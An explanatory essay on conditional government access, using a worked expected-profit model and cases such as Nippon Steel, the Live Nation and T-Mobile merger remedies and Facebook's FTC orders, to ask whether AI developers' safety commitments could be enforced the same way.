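# Why firms accept costly government conditions, and whether AI safety commitments could be secured the same way

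## How a government can trade access for conditions

Governments often let a company merge, sell a product, export goods or win public contracts only if it accepts conditions it would otherwise refuse. The Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel accepted such conditions in June 2025, when it completed its purchase of U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. President Biden had blocked the deal on national security grounds, but President Trump let it go ahead after Nippon Steel signed an agreement with the government. The company promised to invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel's facilities through 2028 (Levy, 2025, *Nippon Steel finalizes $15 billion buyout of U.S. Steel*). It also accepted a "golden share", which lets the government appoint a board member and requires the government's consent before U.S. Steel closes plants or moves jobs abroad. In return, Nippon Steel gained access to the tariff-protected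 American market.

A government grants conditional access when it lets a firm sell, merge, export, operate or win contracts only if the firm accepts stated duties. Here the government's lever, meaning what it could withhold, was approval of the purchase, and the duties were in a national security agreement. The law firm Cravath describes such an agreement as a contract in which the parties accept conditions to get a deal past the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Trump kept Biden's finding that the purchase might threaten national security and disagreed only about whether promises from the companies could deal with the threat.

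When a government offers access on conditions, those conditions bind a firm only if it agrees to them, whereas a general rule such as a pollution standard applies regardless. The government can therefore set terms for a single company without passing a law, and the company can refuse them and go without the access. When every firm in an industry needs the same licence, though, the condition works much like a general rule.

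A firm loses no access if it declines to sign a voluntary pledge, such as the White House accord with AI companies, or later changes its mind. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, in the newsletter Model Republic, describes how little such a pledge can bind a firm. xAI, which develops the Grok models, had said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models. xAI could decide what the threshold covered because it had set the threshold itself.

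### Accepting a condition and keeping it

A simple way to analyse the firm's choice is to compare its expected profits. The figures below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Profit with access | $10 billion |
| O | Outside option: what the firm earns without access | $7 billion |
| C | Cost of complying with the condition | $1 billion |
| q | Chance that the government really withholds access after a refusal | 0.5 |
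| p | Chance that an inspector or someone else catches a firm that cheats | 0.1 |
| L | What the firm loses if that happens | $3 billion |

Take first an honest firm, one that will do whatever it signs. If it accepts, it earns V − C. If it refuses, then with probability q it loses access and earns O; otherwise the government backs down and the firm earns V. Its expected profit from refusing is qO + (1 − q)V, which is the same as V − q(V − O). So it accepts if

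C ≤ q(V − O).

The right-hand side is the highest cost the government can impose in exchange for access. It depends on how much worse off the firm would be without access and on how credible the threat is, meaning how likely the firm thinks the government is to carry it out. In the example, the firm will accept a cost of up to 0.5 × $3 billion, or $1.5 billion, so it agrees to a condition that costs $1 billion. If it could earn $9.5 billion elsewhere, it would accept a cost of only $250 million and would refuse the condition.

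Once the firm has its access, it faces a second decision. Complying costs C, while cheating costs pL on average. It complies only if

C ≤ pL.

In the example, pL is 0.1 × $3 billion, or $300 million. That is well below the $1 billion cost of complying, so the firm signs and then cheats. To make it comply, the government would have to raise p to at least one third or, with p still at 0.1, raise the loss L to at least $10 billion.

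A firm that is ready to cheat signs whenever the smaller of the cost of complying, C, and the expected loss from cheating, pL, is at most q(V − O). If the government toughens the condition until complying costs $5 billion, an honest firm refuses, because q(V − O) is only $1.5 billion. A firm that plans to cheat still signs, because it expects to lose only $300 million. Demanding terms with weak checks therefore drive away honest firms and keep dishonest ones, so the government learns very little from a signature alone.

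Verification covers anything that raises p, such as inspections, audits, required records or rewards for informants. It does not work without a credible threat. The $3 billion loss in the example is the whole value of access, V − O, which assumes that the government always withdraws access from a firm it catches. If the firm expects withdrawal only half the time, L drops to $1.5 billion and p must be at least two thirds. If it expects withdrawal less than a third of the time, L is below $1 billion and even perfect detection will not make it comply, unless fines or criminal charges add to the loss.

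Some duties are much easier to verify than others. In September 2025 U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025), the White House threatened to use the golden share, and the company reversed its decision. Nobody can idle a steel plant in secret, so the probability of detecting a violation was close to one. Even so, the steelworkers' union and U.S. Steel disagreed about what the agreement required. The union accused the company of trying to escape its commitments, and the company replied that it was in full compliance. The protections for Granite City also expire in 2027, while those for the other plants last until 2035. An outsider would find it far harder to check an AI developer's promise to test a model before its own staff start using it.

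The two conditions leave out a lot. They treat the choice as a single calculation by a firm that cares only about average profit, but some managers obey an agreement just because they signed it. The conditions still help separate cases where the firm had little reason to sign from cases where it had little reason to comply.

### Why firms accept more than the threat alone would justify

Delay can hurt a firm more than the condition would. In *Art of the deal*, Coate studied mergers before the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). When the FTC objects to a merger, the companies can fight in court, abandon the deal, or settle. Merging firms have won roughly half of the cases that went to court, but a fight over one small line of business can hold up the whole transaction. In the meantime, skilled staff leave, customers sign with other suppliers, and the financing becomes riskier. Coate notes that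 the pressure is weaker when the two firms compete in everything they do, because the deal then has no uncontested part to delay.

A firm that refuses loses profit D through delay, whoever wins in the end. It therefore accepts the condition if C ≤ q(V − O) + D. If D is $1 billion, the firm in the example will accept a condition costing up to $2.5 billion instead of $1.5 billion. It will accept one costing up to $1 billion even if it is certain to win.

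Money the firm has already spent has a similar effect, because many investments are worth little outside the market for which they were made, and this lowers the firm's outside option. The spending by itself should not affect the choice, since the money is gone whether the firm accepts or refuses. If O falls from $7 billion to $5 billion once the firm has built its factory, the most the firm will bear rises from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It gives a government a reason to name its terms late, and gives firms that foresee this a reason to invest less. Nippon Steel kept adding commitments in the year and a half between announcing its purchase and completing it, which fits both explanations, since the delay was expensive and walking away became harder over time.

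Uncertainty about the law also pushes firms to settle. Ginsburg and Wright (2016), in *Antitrust Settlements*, compare a company facing a competition agency to a criminal defendant considering a plea bargain. Both weigh the strength of the evidence, the cost of a trial and the uncertainty of the result. A firm that dislikes risk will accept a settlement that costs it more than q(V − O) to avoid that uncertainty. Firms also settle because a public fight with a regulator brings bad publicity, and because they may need the same regulator's approval again.

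Finally, a condition reduces a firm's profit less if its rivals must meet it too. A cost that all firms bear mostly raises prices instead of sending one firm's customers to its rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies a standard model of competition to companies using AI. In this model, if five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from zero to one), a small rise in unit costs for all five reduces each firm's profit by only about 27% as much as the same rise for that firm alone. A firm may therefore support a condition as an industry standard even if it would resist being the only one to face it.

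### Why the government settles, and when its threat weakens

Antitrust agencies settle most of the time. Ginsburg and Wright report that the FTC settled 93% of its competition cases from 1995 to 2011. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division took a merger of tax software companies to trial in 2011, its first trial since 2004. Agencies usually settle through a consent decree, which a court enters as an order; the FTC's own version is a consent order. According to the Global Antitrust Institute's *Public Roundtable Series on the Relationship Between Competition and Regulation* (2018), an agency that settles gets relief sooner, avoids the expense of a trial, and can put its staff to work on other cases. It also avoids the risk of losing and setting a precedent that weakens its next threat to sue.

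Because both sides want to avoid court, the terms can differ greatly from what a court would order. The most that a firm will bear is q(V − O) + D, and none of those quantities measures the harm that the agency is supposed to prevent. Nevada's attorney general approved a merger of health insurers after the merged company agreed to donate $15 million to health-related activities, including a university nursing programme. In South Africa, Walmart promised no layoffs for two years and an investment of at least 100 million rand when it bought the retailer Massmart, although a tribunal had found that the merger raised no competition concerns. Ginsburg and Wright regard such terms as abuses of the agency's position. Their objection deserves weight, but they belong to one side of the debate. Wright directed the Global Antitrust Institute when it filed its comment, and Ginsburg chaired its advisory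 board. A government that attached AI safety testing to a merger approval or an unrelated contract would be using the same freedom and would face the same objection.

After a settlement, the agency also has to check compliance, often for years. In 2012 the FTC division that polices competition settlements had a staff of thirteen. Some decrees give the agency better access to evidence. When Google bought ITA, a maker of airfare search software, the decree let the Antitrust Division inspect documents and interview employees, which directly raises p. Decrees can also outlive their purpose. The Global Antitrust Institute cites a 1956 decree about IBM's tabulating machines, which the Division agreed to wind down only in 1996, when the computer industry looked little like the one the decree described.

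A government's threat to withhold access weakens when the government depends on the firm. Withholding access would then hurt the government too, and the firm knows this, so q falls. After President Trump and Elon Musk fell out in June 2025, the White House told the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of their contracts with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Reuters put SpaceX's federal contracts at about $22 billion. Officials concluded that most of them were too important to cut, according to Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025), which cited the Wall Street Journal. Senator Elizabeth Warren gave one reason in a letter: SpaceX's Dragon capsule was the only American vessel able to carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station. The White House was looking for ways to retaliate, not trying to secure a safety condition, but the same dependence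 would have weakened a threat made for that purpose.

In the worked example, if q drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the highest cost the firm will accept drops from $1.5 billion to $300 million, so it refuses the $1 billion condition it would have accepted at 0.5. If nobody else can do the work, a large contract gives the government less leverage than its dollar value suggests. The government can recover some of that leverage by paying for a second supplier before it needs one.

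### Two models of investment in AI safety

Firms sometimes ask for regulation, which is hard to explain if conditions only ever hurt them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) offers one explanation. It models a supply chain in which one firm develops a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. The two firms share revenue as partners, so the results do not describe what happens between rival developers.

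In the simplest version, the regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the developer brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Revenue grows in proportion to the final safety level, and each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. The table gives the results when every cost and revenue parameter equals one and the firms split revenue equally.

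| Rule | Safety level the developer reaches | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.49, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row shows how a weak rule can backfire. The specialist must reach 0.49 whatever the developer does, so the developer stops investing and leaves all the work to the specialist. The final product is slightly less safe than with no rule. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such weak rule exists for every revenue split that gives both firms a share. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource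 safety?*, Laufer compares such a rule to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers.

In the third row, both firms face a suitable minimum. Safety doubles and both firms earn more. They could not have reached this result on their own, because each does better when only the other invests. The rule works as a commitment device that lets each firm invest knowing that the other must too. C is negative in the acceptance condition, so the firms would accept the rule even if the government had no lever.

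This depends heavily on the assumption that customers pay for safety. If the main danger is to people other than the buyer and seller, greater safety may not raise revenue, and the extra profit in the third row may disappear. According to the article in Fast Company Middle East, the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether audits, liability or taxes would work best.

Tsoy studies a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can then add their own safety training and decide how much to produce. Accidents cost the firms money. Accidents become rarer as the total amount of safety data grows, but each additional example helps less than the one before.

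In this model, competition makes the downstream firms invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the industry as a whole. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Winning those customers raises the firm's own profit but only moves sales within the industry. The provider invests too little by the same measure, because it pays for its safety work in full and recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose that the firms pay by subscription and do some safety training themselves, that the provider's bargaining power is one half, and that its data carry over to the firms' tasks at a rate of one half (an exponent in the model). The provider then collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise joint profit. These comparisons are based on profit, and in the main analysis even the broader measure of welfare leaves out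 the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard for the downstream firms never reduces the provider's investment, and a minimum for the provider never reduces total investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier study's simpler cost function and to its not explicitly modeling competition and bargaining. The order of moves probably matters too. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the firms fix the revenue split before anyone invests, whereas Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee afterwards and can charge for having made compliance cheaper. So a rule on downstream firms alone may backfire under some contracts but not others. Strict rules in Tsoy's model also reduce profits, and may lead firms to give up the technology or the provider to leave the market.

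Firms can bargain for lower fees if they have an outside option, either another provider or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Tsoy finds that having this option does not in itself change how much anyone invests in safety. But total investment is generally lower when firms actually rely on the open-weight model, because they no longer benefit from the provider's safety work. The analysis also assumes that the firms are alike and that none of them can use AI to drive out the rest. It covers errors such as toxic output or bad advice and excludes catastrophic risks, so it is little evidence that the market will pay for protection against the worst outcomes.

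Both models assume that the regulator can enforce its minimum standards perfectly, and the third row of the table shows what could happen if it can't. Once the developer has invested, the specialist could stop at a safety level of 0.75 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25, while the developer's profit would fall to 0.125, less than it earns with no rule. To prevent this, pL must be at least 0.0625 for the specialist. If it is lower, a developer that expects this has no reason to support the rule, even though both firms would gain if it were followed.

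## Merger remedies: Live Nation and T-Mobile

A merger remedy is a condition that a competition agency sets for allowing a merger. A structural remedy makes the companies sell something, such as a subsidiary, a chain of shops or a block of radio spectrum, so that another firm can compete with them. A behavioural remedy leaves the merged company whole but restricts what it may do. A sale happens once, and anyone can see whether it took place, but a company has to keep a promise about its conduct for years, often against its commercial interest.

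### How a merger case becomes a settlement

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the FTC and then wait, usually for 30 days. One of the two agencies reviews the deal, and if it has doubts, it sends a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then cannot close the deal until they have complied and a further waiting period has ended. Live Nation, the largest American concert promoter, and Ticketmaster, the largest ticketing company, agreed to merge in February 2009. According to the Justice Department's *United States et al. v. Ticketmaster Entertainment, Inc. et al* (2010), the investigation lasted eleven and a half months and involved more than 2.5 million documents and over 250 interviews.

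The department cannot block a merger itself, so it threatens to sue in federal court to stop the deal. Before suing, its staff tell the companies which markets worry them, and the companies offer changes. In this case, the department objected to the merger's effect on ticketing for major concert venues, where Live Nation had just started to compete with Ticketmaster. It did not object to most of the combined business, including concert promotion, so the companies could make concessions in ticketing and keep the rest of the deal.

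Once the two sides agree, the department files the lawsuit and the settlement together. On 25 January 2010, it and 17 states sued to block the merger of Live Nation and Ticketmaster and proposed a consent decree that would end the suit. The companies merged the same day (Nakashima 2010, *Live Nation, Ticketmaster merge after approval*).

The court reviewed the settlement after the companies had merged. Under the Tunney Act, the department must publish the proposed decree, explain its likely effect on competition, take public comments for 60 days and respond to them. A judge then decides whether the decree is in the public interest. Judges consider whether the terms are clear, enforceable and suited to the harm alleged in the complaint, but they defer heavily to the government and may approve a decree weaker than the one they would have ordered after a trial. The Ticketmaster proposal drew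 twelve comments. Judge Rosemary Collyer entered the decree on 30 July 2010, six months after the companies merged, when a refusal would have left her with a completed merger to undo. The FTC's merger settlements do not need a judge's approval. Instead, the commissioners vote on a consent order and take public comments.

The last stage is monitoring. The Ticketmaster decree had no independent monitor, but it let the Justice Department inspect the company's records, interview its staff and demand written reports under oath. The court kept the power to punish violations.

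Merging firms accept these conditions because the deal is usually worth far more to them than the conditions cost. Live Nation's purchase of Ticketmaster was an $889 million deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Live Nation settles with Justice Department, avoiding skirmish over ticketing practices* (2019). Shares in both companies rose by about 15% on the day the Justice Department approved it with conditions. The rise partly reflects relief that the deal was going through, so it doesn't measure the cost of the conditions, but it does show that investors preferred the merger with conditions to no merger.

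Deadlines add to the pressure, because a merger agreement normally sets a date after which either company can walk away or ask for better terms. When a lawsuit by a group of states held up the merger of the mobile carriers T-Mobile and Sprint, the date in their agreement passed in November 2019. T-Mobile then renegotiated, and Sprint's main owner, SoftBank, gave up about 49 million shares in the merged company, even though the merging companies won the case.

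### Sixteen years of Live Nation decrees

The 2010 decree was partly structural. Ticketmaster had to sell Paciolan, a ticketing subsidiary, and license its software to AEG, the second-largest concert promoter, which the department hoped would become a rival in ticketing. But venues needed Live Nation's concerts, so Live Nation could still use the concerts to keep them with Ticketmaster. The department therefore had Live Nation promise that for ten years it would not retaliate against a venue for using another ticketing company, or threaten to withhold concerts for that reason.

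The wording made a violation hard to prove. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2010), sending a venue fewer concerts was retaliation only if Live Nation's purpose was to punish it for using or considering a rival. Taking a better deal from a competing venue did not count, and a drop in the number of shows did not by itself create a presumption of a violation. Promoters can have many innocent reasons to prefer one arena to another, so anyone alleging retaliation had to prove the motive. The best witnesses were the venues, which depended on Live Nation for future bookings.

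In its *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020), the Justice Department alleged repeated violations since 2012 and described six venues, which it left unnamed to protect them. One picked a competitor with a better financial offer in 2017, even though a Live Nation promoter had threatened to withhold concerts. Live Nation had expected to book three or four shows a year there but booked none the following year. At another venue that refused to switch to Ticketmaster, Live Nation's shows fell by almost half on average between 2011 and 2015. An executive at a third said Ticketmaster's president had warned that the response to choosing a rival would be "nuclear". A fourth received a competitive bid but decided the risk was too great and renewed with Ticketmaster, so the threat worked without Live Nation having to cancel any shows.

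Live Nation denied the allegations. No court ruled on them, because the two sides settled again and extended the promises by five and a half years, to the end of 2025. Most ticketing contracts last three to five years, so the department reasoned that nearly every venue would get at least one chance to choose freely. The new terms also made violations easier to catch and prove:

- An independent monitor would investigate and report on compliance.
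- Live Nation had to tell venues about the decree and encourage them to report violations to the government.
- The government had to show only that a violation was more likely than not, and did not need to identify particular concerts that Live Nation had withheld.
- Each violation would cost Live Nation $1 million.

The $1 million penalty was small. If it were the only sanction and the chance of detection were one in ten, a threat to a venue would cost the company $100,000 on average. According to the department's motion, a venue can earn hundreds of thousands of dollars from a single concert, and an exclusive ticketing contract usually covers years of events. A judge could add penalties for contempt of court. The government could also go back to court and ask for a break-up, which would be a far larger loss, but Live Nation had little reason to expect one for most of the decree's life.

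The government did eventually seek a breakup. In May 2024 the Justice Department and a large group of states sued Live Nation for monopolisation. "It is time to break up Live Nation–Ticketmaster," said Attorney General Merrick Garland, as quoted by Morris and Nagpaul (2024). A week after the trial began in March 2026, the department, by then under President Trump, settled without requiring a sale of Ticketmaster. Axios' *Live Nation and Ticketmaster lose antitrust case* (2026) reported that some of the department's own antitrust officials had objected.

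Thirty-three states and the District of Columbia continued the case without the Justice Department. On 15 April the jury found for them on every core federal antitrust claim and put the average overcharge at $1.72 a ticket, according to *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026). The jury found an illegal monopoly in ticketing for major concert venues, the market that the department had set out to protect in 2010, although it was not deciding whether Live Nation had violated the decrees. On that evidence the decrees failed, whether Live Nation broke their terms or found ways around them.

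The federal settlement again relies mainly on behavioural terms. For eight years, Live Nation would open its ticketing system to rivals, limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years, and cap its main service fee at 15% in its own amphitheatres. It would also give up 13 venues and set aside $280 million for the states' claims. The penalty for each violation would rise to $5 million.

AEG (2026) asked the judge to reject the deal. Under the deal, venues with up to four years left on an exclusive contract could use a rival for only one event a year, which AEG estimated would open about 170 of 7,500 events to competition. AEG also objected to keeping the previous monitor, who had been unable to prevent the conduct that led to the lawsuit. AEG competes with Live Nation and would gain from a break-up, so its forecasts warrant some caution. But the attempt to create a strong new rival has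 also disappointed. Since the merger, AEG's ticketing company, AXS, has not won a contract at any NBA or NHL arena outside AEG's own network.

The Justice Department defends the settlement mainly on speed, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. It argues that artists and venues would get relief much sooner than the states could deliver it through their verdict. This is a real advantage, since Houghton expects appeals to delay any break-up order into 2028. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *Live Nation’s DOJ Settlement Is Good Deal for States, Consumers* (2026), adds that Live Nation probably would not have agreed to a break-up anyway. But quick relief is worth much less if the new promises work no better than the old ones.

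Live Nation could also weaken the threat without winning in court. In October 2026 it disclosed that it had been in contact with the White House before the settlement, including a February call between Trump and its chief executive, Michael Rapino. A company that believes the president may call off a lawsuit has less reason to fear the officials who filed it. By late November Judge Arun Subramanian had not ruled on the settlement. Live Nation also wanted him to throw out the verdict, arguing that the states had not proved economic harm to venues (Houghton 2026, *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict*). If the verdict stands, a trial on whether to break up the company could start in February 2027.

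### T-Mobile, Sprint and Dish

T-Mobile and Sprint announced their merger, worth about $26 billion, in April 2018. The merger would cut the number of national mobile networks in the United States from four to three. The Justice Department agreed to it in July 2019 on the condition that the satellite television company Dish take Sprint's place as the fourth network. Dish had been buying spectrum for years but had no mobile network of its own.

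The merging companies had to sell Dish the prepaid brand Boost Mobile and most of Sprint's other prepaid business, with more than nine million customers, for $1.4 billion. Dish could also buy some of Sprint's spectrum later for about $3.6 billion. T-Mobile had to offer Dish at least 20,000 cell sites and hundreds of shops that the merged company no longer needed. It also had to let Dish resell service on T-Mobile's network for seven years while Dish built its own. The Justice Department also included the easier standard of proof that it would soon add to the Live Nation decree.

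Dish also promised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses spectrum, that its 5G network would cover 70% of the population by June 2023, and agreed to pay up to $2.2 billion if it missed its targets. In return, the FCC gave it more time to use spectrum licences it risked losing. In February 2020 Judge Victor Marrero rejected the states' attempt to block the merger, partly because he expected Dish to become a serious competitor. He also doubted that Sprint could keep competing nationally on its own. The merger closed that April.

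Dish announced that it had met the 70% target on time, but Boost lost customers. It had about seven million at the end of 2024, roughly two million fewer than when Dish bought it. In its first years under Dish, Boost relied on the network of T-Mobile, the company it was supposed to challenge. In 2021 Dish complained that T-Mobile planned to switch off Sprint's old 3G network while many Boost customers still had phones that needed it. The Justice Department warned both companies about the risk to those customers, and T-Mobile postponed the shutdown by three months. Dish signed up AT&T as its main network partner, and in 2024 it let its option to buy the Sprint spectrum lapse.

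In May 2025 the FCC began to examine whether EchoStar, by then Dish's parent company, had met its obligations and was making proper use of its spectrum. EchoStar complained that the review had kept it from making decisions about Boost. In August it agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion, and it then agreed to sell more to SpaceX, for about $17 billion in September and about $2.6 billion in November. EchoStar said it would shut down much of its own network, and Boost would mainly sell service over AT&T's network.

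The remedy failed to replace Sprint with a fourth national network, even though the central promises were kept. T-Mobile handed over the prepaid business, and Dish built the coverage, which regulators could measure. But a carrier can cover 70% of the population and still have too few customers to pay for the network, and regulators can't order people to switch to Boost. Dish also had a valuable alternative, because its spectrum was worth tens of billions of dollars to other companies even if its mobile business never made money.

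Whether the government should have blocked the merger depends on how long Sprint would have lasted by itself, and Marrero may have been right about Sprint even though he was wrong about Dish. Calling the remedy structural is a little misleading. The buyer of a complete, working carrier would have been independent from the first day. Dish got customers but still had to build a network, and it needed years of cooperation from its largest supplier, which was also its competitor.

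### How often merger remedies succeed

The FTC has twice reviewed its own merger orders to learn how remedies usually turn out, which the Live Nation and T-Mobile cases alone can't show. In *A Study of the Commission's Divestiture Process* (1999), FTC staff examined 37 sales of businesses or assets under orders from 1990 to 1994 and judged 28 successful, meaning that the buyer had managed to operate in the market.

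The second study, *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017), covered 89 orders. For 50 of them, staff interviewed the buyers, the merged companies, competitors and customers, and collected sales figures. They called a remedy a success if competition stayed at its earlier level or returned to it within about two to three years, and a qualified success if that took longer. More than 80% of these 50 orders succeeded, counting qualified successes. Staff used shorter questionnaires for 15 other orders on supermarkets, pharmacies, hospitals and similar businesses, and the FTC's existing records for the remaining 24, on medicines.

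| Type of remedy | 1999 study: buyer operated successfully | 2017 study: competition maintained or restored |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of an ongoing business | 19 of 22 | All |
| Sale of selected assets | 9 of 15 | About 70% |
| Remedies for vertical mergers, mostly rules on conduct | Not covered | All four |

The two studies measured success differently, but both found that a buyer does better with a business that already has its own staff, suppliers and customers than with a set of assets that it must turn into one. Dish bought something closer to a set of assets. So did Haggen, a supermarket chain with 18 stores, which bought 146 more in 2015 when the FTC required Albertsons and Safeway to sell stores before merging. Haggen filed for bankruptcy within the year, but the case came too late to be counted in the 2017 study.

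The figures for behavioural remedies are much weaker evidence. Only four of the cases were vertical mergers, which are between companies at different stages of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and its supplier. FTC staff were also evaluating the FTC's own work, relied largely on interviews, and did not estimate what happened to prices.

In *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2014), the economist John Kwoka pooled published studies that measured price changes after particular American mergers. Prices rose after most of them. Prices also rose on average after mergers that the agencies had approved with remedies, and they rose more when the remedy was behavioural than when it was a sale of assets. Kwoka concluded that the agencies were too lenient and that their remedies often failed to protect customers.

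Two economists at the FTC, Michael Vita and David Osinski, criticised Kwoka's method. Few of the mergers in his sample had any remedy, and very few had a behavioural one. Most came from a handful of industries, such as airlines, petrol and hospitals, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the economy. Vita and Osinski also faulted him for averaging the price changes without properly accounting for how precise each estimate was. Kwoka stood by his conclusions in a published reply.

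The sample seems too small to support any exact figure for behavioural remedies. The averages are also hard to interpret, because agencies impose remedies on the mergers that worry them most, and prices might have risen even further without them. Kwoka's results therefore show that remedies often don't prevent a price rise, but not that they have no effect. His ranking of the two types of remedy fits the Live Nation case, but the FTC's finding that selling a complete business works more reliably than selling parts of one is better supported.

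### The agencies change their minds

American agencies have changed their position on behavioural remedies about as often as the presidency has changed hands. Under President Obama, the Justice Department used them in several large mergers, including Live Nation's, and its 2011 guide to merger remedies treated them as useful, especially for vertical mergers.

Makan Delrahim, who ran the Antitrust Division in Trump's first term, argued that such decrees turned a law enforcement agency into a regulator, and he withdrew the 2011 guide. His division's 2020 manual, which AEG quotes against the new settlement, allowed a behavioural remedy on its own only if the companies proved that the merger brought significant efficiencies they could not get otherwise, that a structural remedy was impossible, that the promises would completely cure the harm, and that the government could enforce them effectively.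 But less than a year before the manual came out, Delrahim had extended Live Nation's behavioural decree instead of seeking a break-up.

The Biden administration repealed the manual in April 2022, but not because it preferred behavioural remedies. Jonathan Kanter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, was sceptical of merger settlements in general and preferred to sue to block harmful deals. FTC Chair Lina Khan took a similar view and hired Kwoka as her chief economist. Companies sometimes responded by arranging asset sales themselves and asking a judge to accept them. In December 2024 a federal judge rejected such a plan from the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons, which had offered to sell 579 stores to a wholesaler with little experience of running shops.

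Settlements returned in 2025. Andrew Ferguson, Trump's FTC chairman, said he preferred sales of complete businesses and was wary of promises about conduct. Even so, that June the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic in exchange for a promise not to agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. The Live Nation settlement went further, since the government had sued for a break-up and then accepted another set of promises.

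A settlement with the federal government may not end a case, however, because state attorneys general can also sue under federal antitrust law. They failed to block T-Mobile's merger with Sprint in 2020, but they won a verdict against Live Nation, so a judge could still order the sale of Ticketmaster that the Justice Department gave up seeking. Axios expects the win to encourage other states to bring cases. If it does, a company negotiating with a federal agency would also have to consider the risk of state lawsuits.

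## Settlements with Facebook and Boeing

A government can also set conditions when it settles with a firm it accuses of breaking the law. The government agrees not to prosecute or go to trial, and the firm promises to reform. Facebook signed such a settlement with the FTC in 2012, after the agency accused it of deceiving users about their privacy. Boeing signed one with the Justice Department in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. In both cases the government later concluded that the firm had broken its promises.

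### What Facebook's assessor checked

The FTC's complaint alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and had then shared it or made it public. When a member of the public asked for a fine, the FTC (2012) replied that the law did not let it seek one for this kind of offence. But Facebook could face civil penalties if it violated the consent order, so the order created a new financial threat.

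The order was to last 20 years. Facebook had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and hire an independent outside assessor to examine it within 180 days and then every two years. The assessor had to certify that the programme met the order's requirements, according to *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group that had complained to the FTC about Facebook. Facebook paid the assessor and chose the accounting firm PwC for the role, subject to the FTC's approval.

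In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about the friends of anyone who installed them. Roughly 300,000 people installed Kogan's app, and data on up to 87 million users reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to Free Press' *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed*. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper article in December 2015. It told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data but did not warn the users. PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 still concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. The FTC opened its investigation only after newspapers exposed the affair in March 2018.

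PwC missed the problem largely because its task did not include tracing where users' data went after an app had collected it. Facebook's managers described the company's privacy controls, and PwC examined whether those controls existed, suited the company and operated as described. Facebook's own software gave Kogan the data, and he broke Facebook's rules by passing it on outside Facebook's systems.

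Facebook's main protection against this was written rules for app developers, which it enforced after learning of a violation. An assessor could confirm that Facebook had such rules and sometimes punished developers, without learning how many others ignored them. According to the government's 2019 complaint, Facebook did not screen developers before giving them data, and its punishments depended partly on how much money a developer brought in. The assessments were likely to reveal a missing policy, but did little to raise p, the chance of catching actual misuse of data.

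An assessor that depends on the firm for repeat business also has a reason to avoid harsh findings. Facebook would need about ten more assessments under the order, and it could hire a different assessor for them. This may have made PwC less inclined to probe, but the task was so narrow that an assessor chosen and paid by the FTC might have reached the same result.

### The $5 billion order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists the government's three allegations: that Facebook misled users about how far they could control their data, misled them about what it made available to third parties, and failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme.

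The new order required Facebook to create a privacy committee of independent directors, and only that committee could remove the officers in charge of compliance. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and those officers had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied with the order, and a false certification could bring them civil or criminal penalties, according to the FTC (2019). Shareholders would therefore no longer bear the whole loss if the company cheated, because part of it would fall on these executives.

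The order also tried to fix the assessments. Facebook still paid for them, but the assessor now had to gather facts, take samples and run tests itself, and could not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers asserted. The order barred Facebook from misleading the assessor and let the FTC remove an assessor it considered unsuitable.

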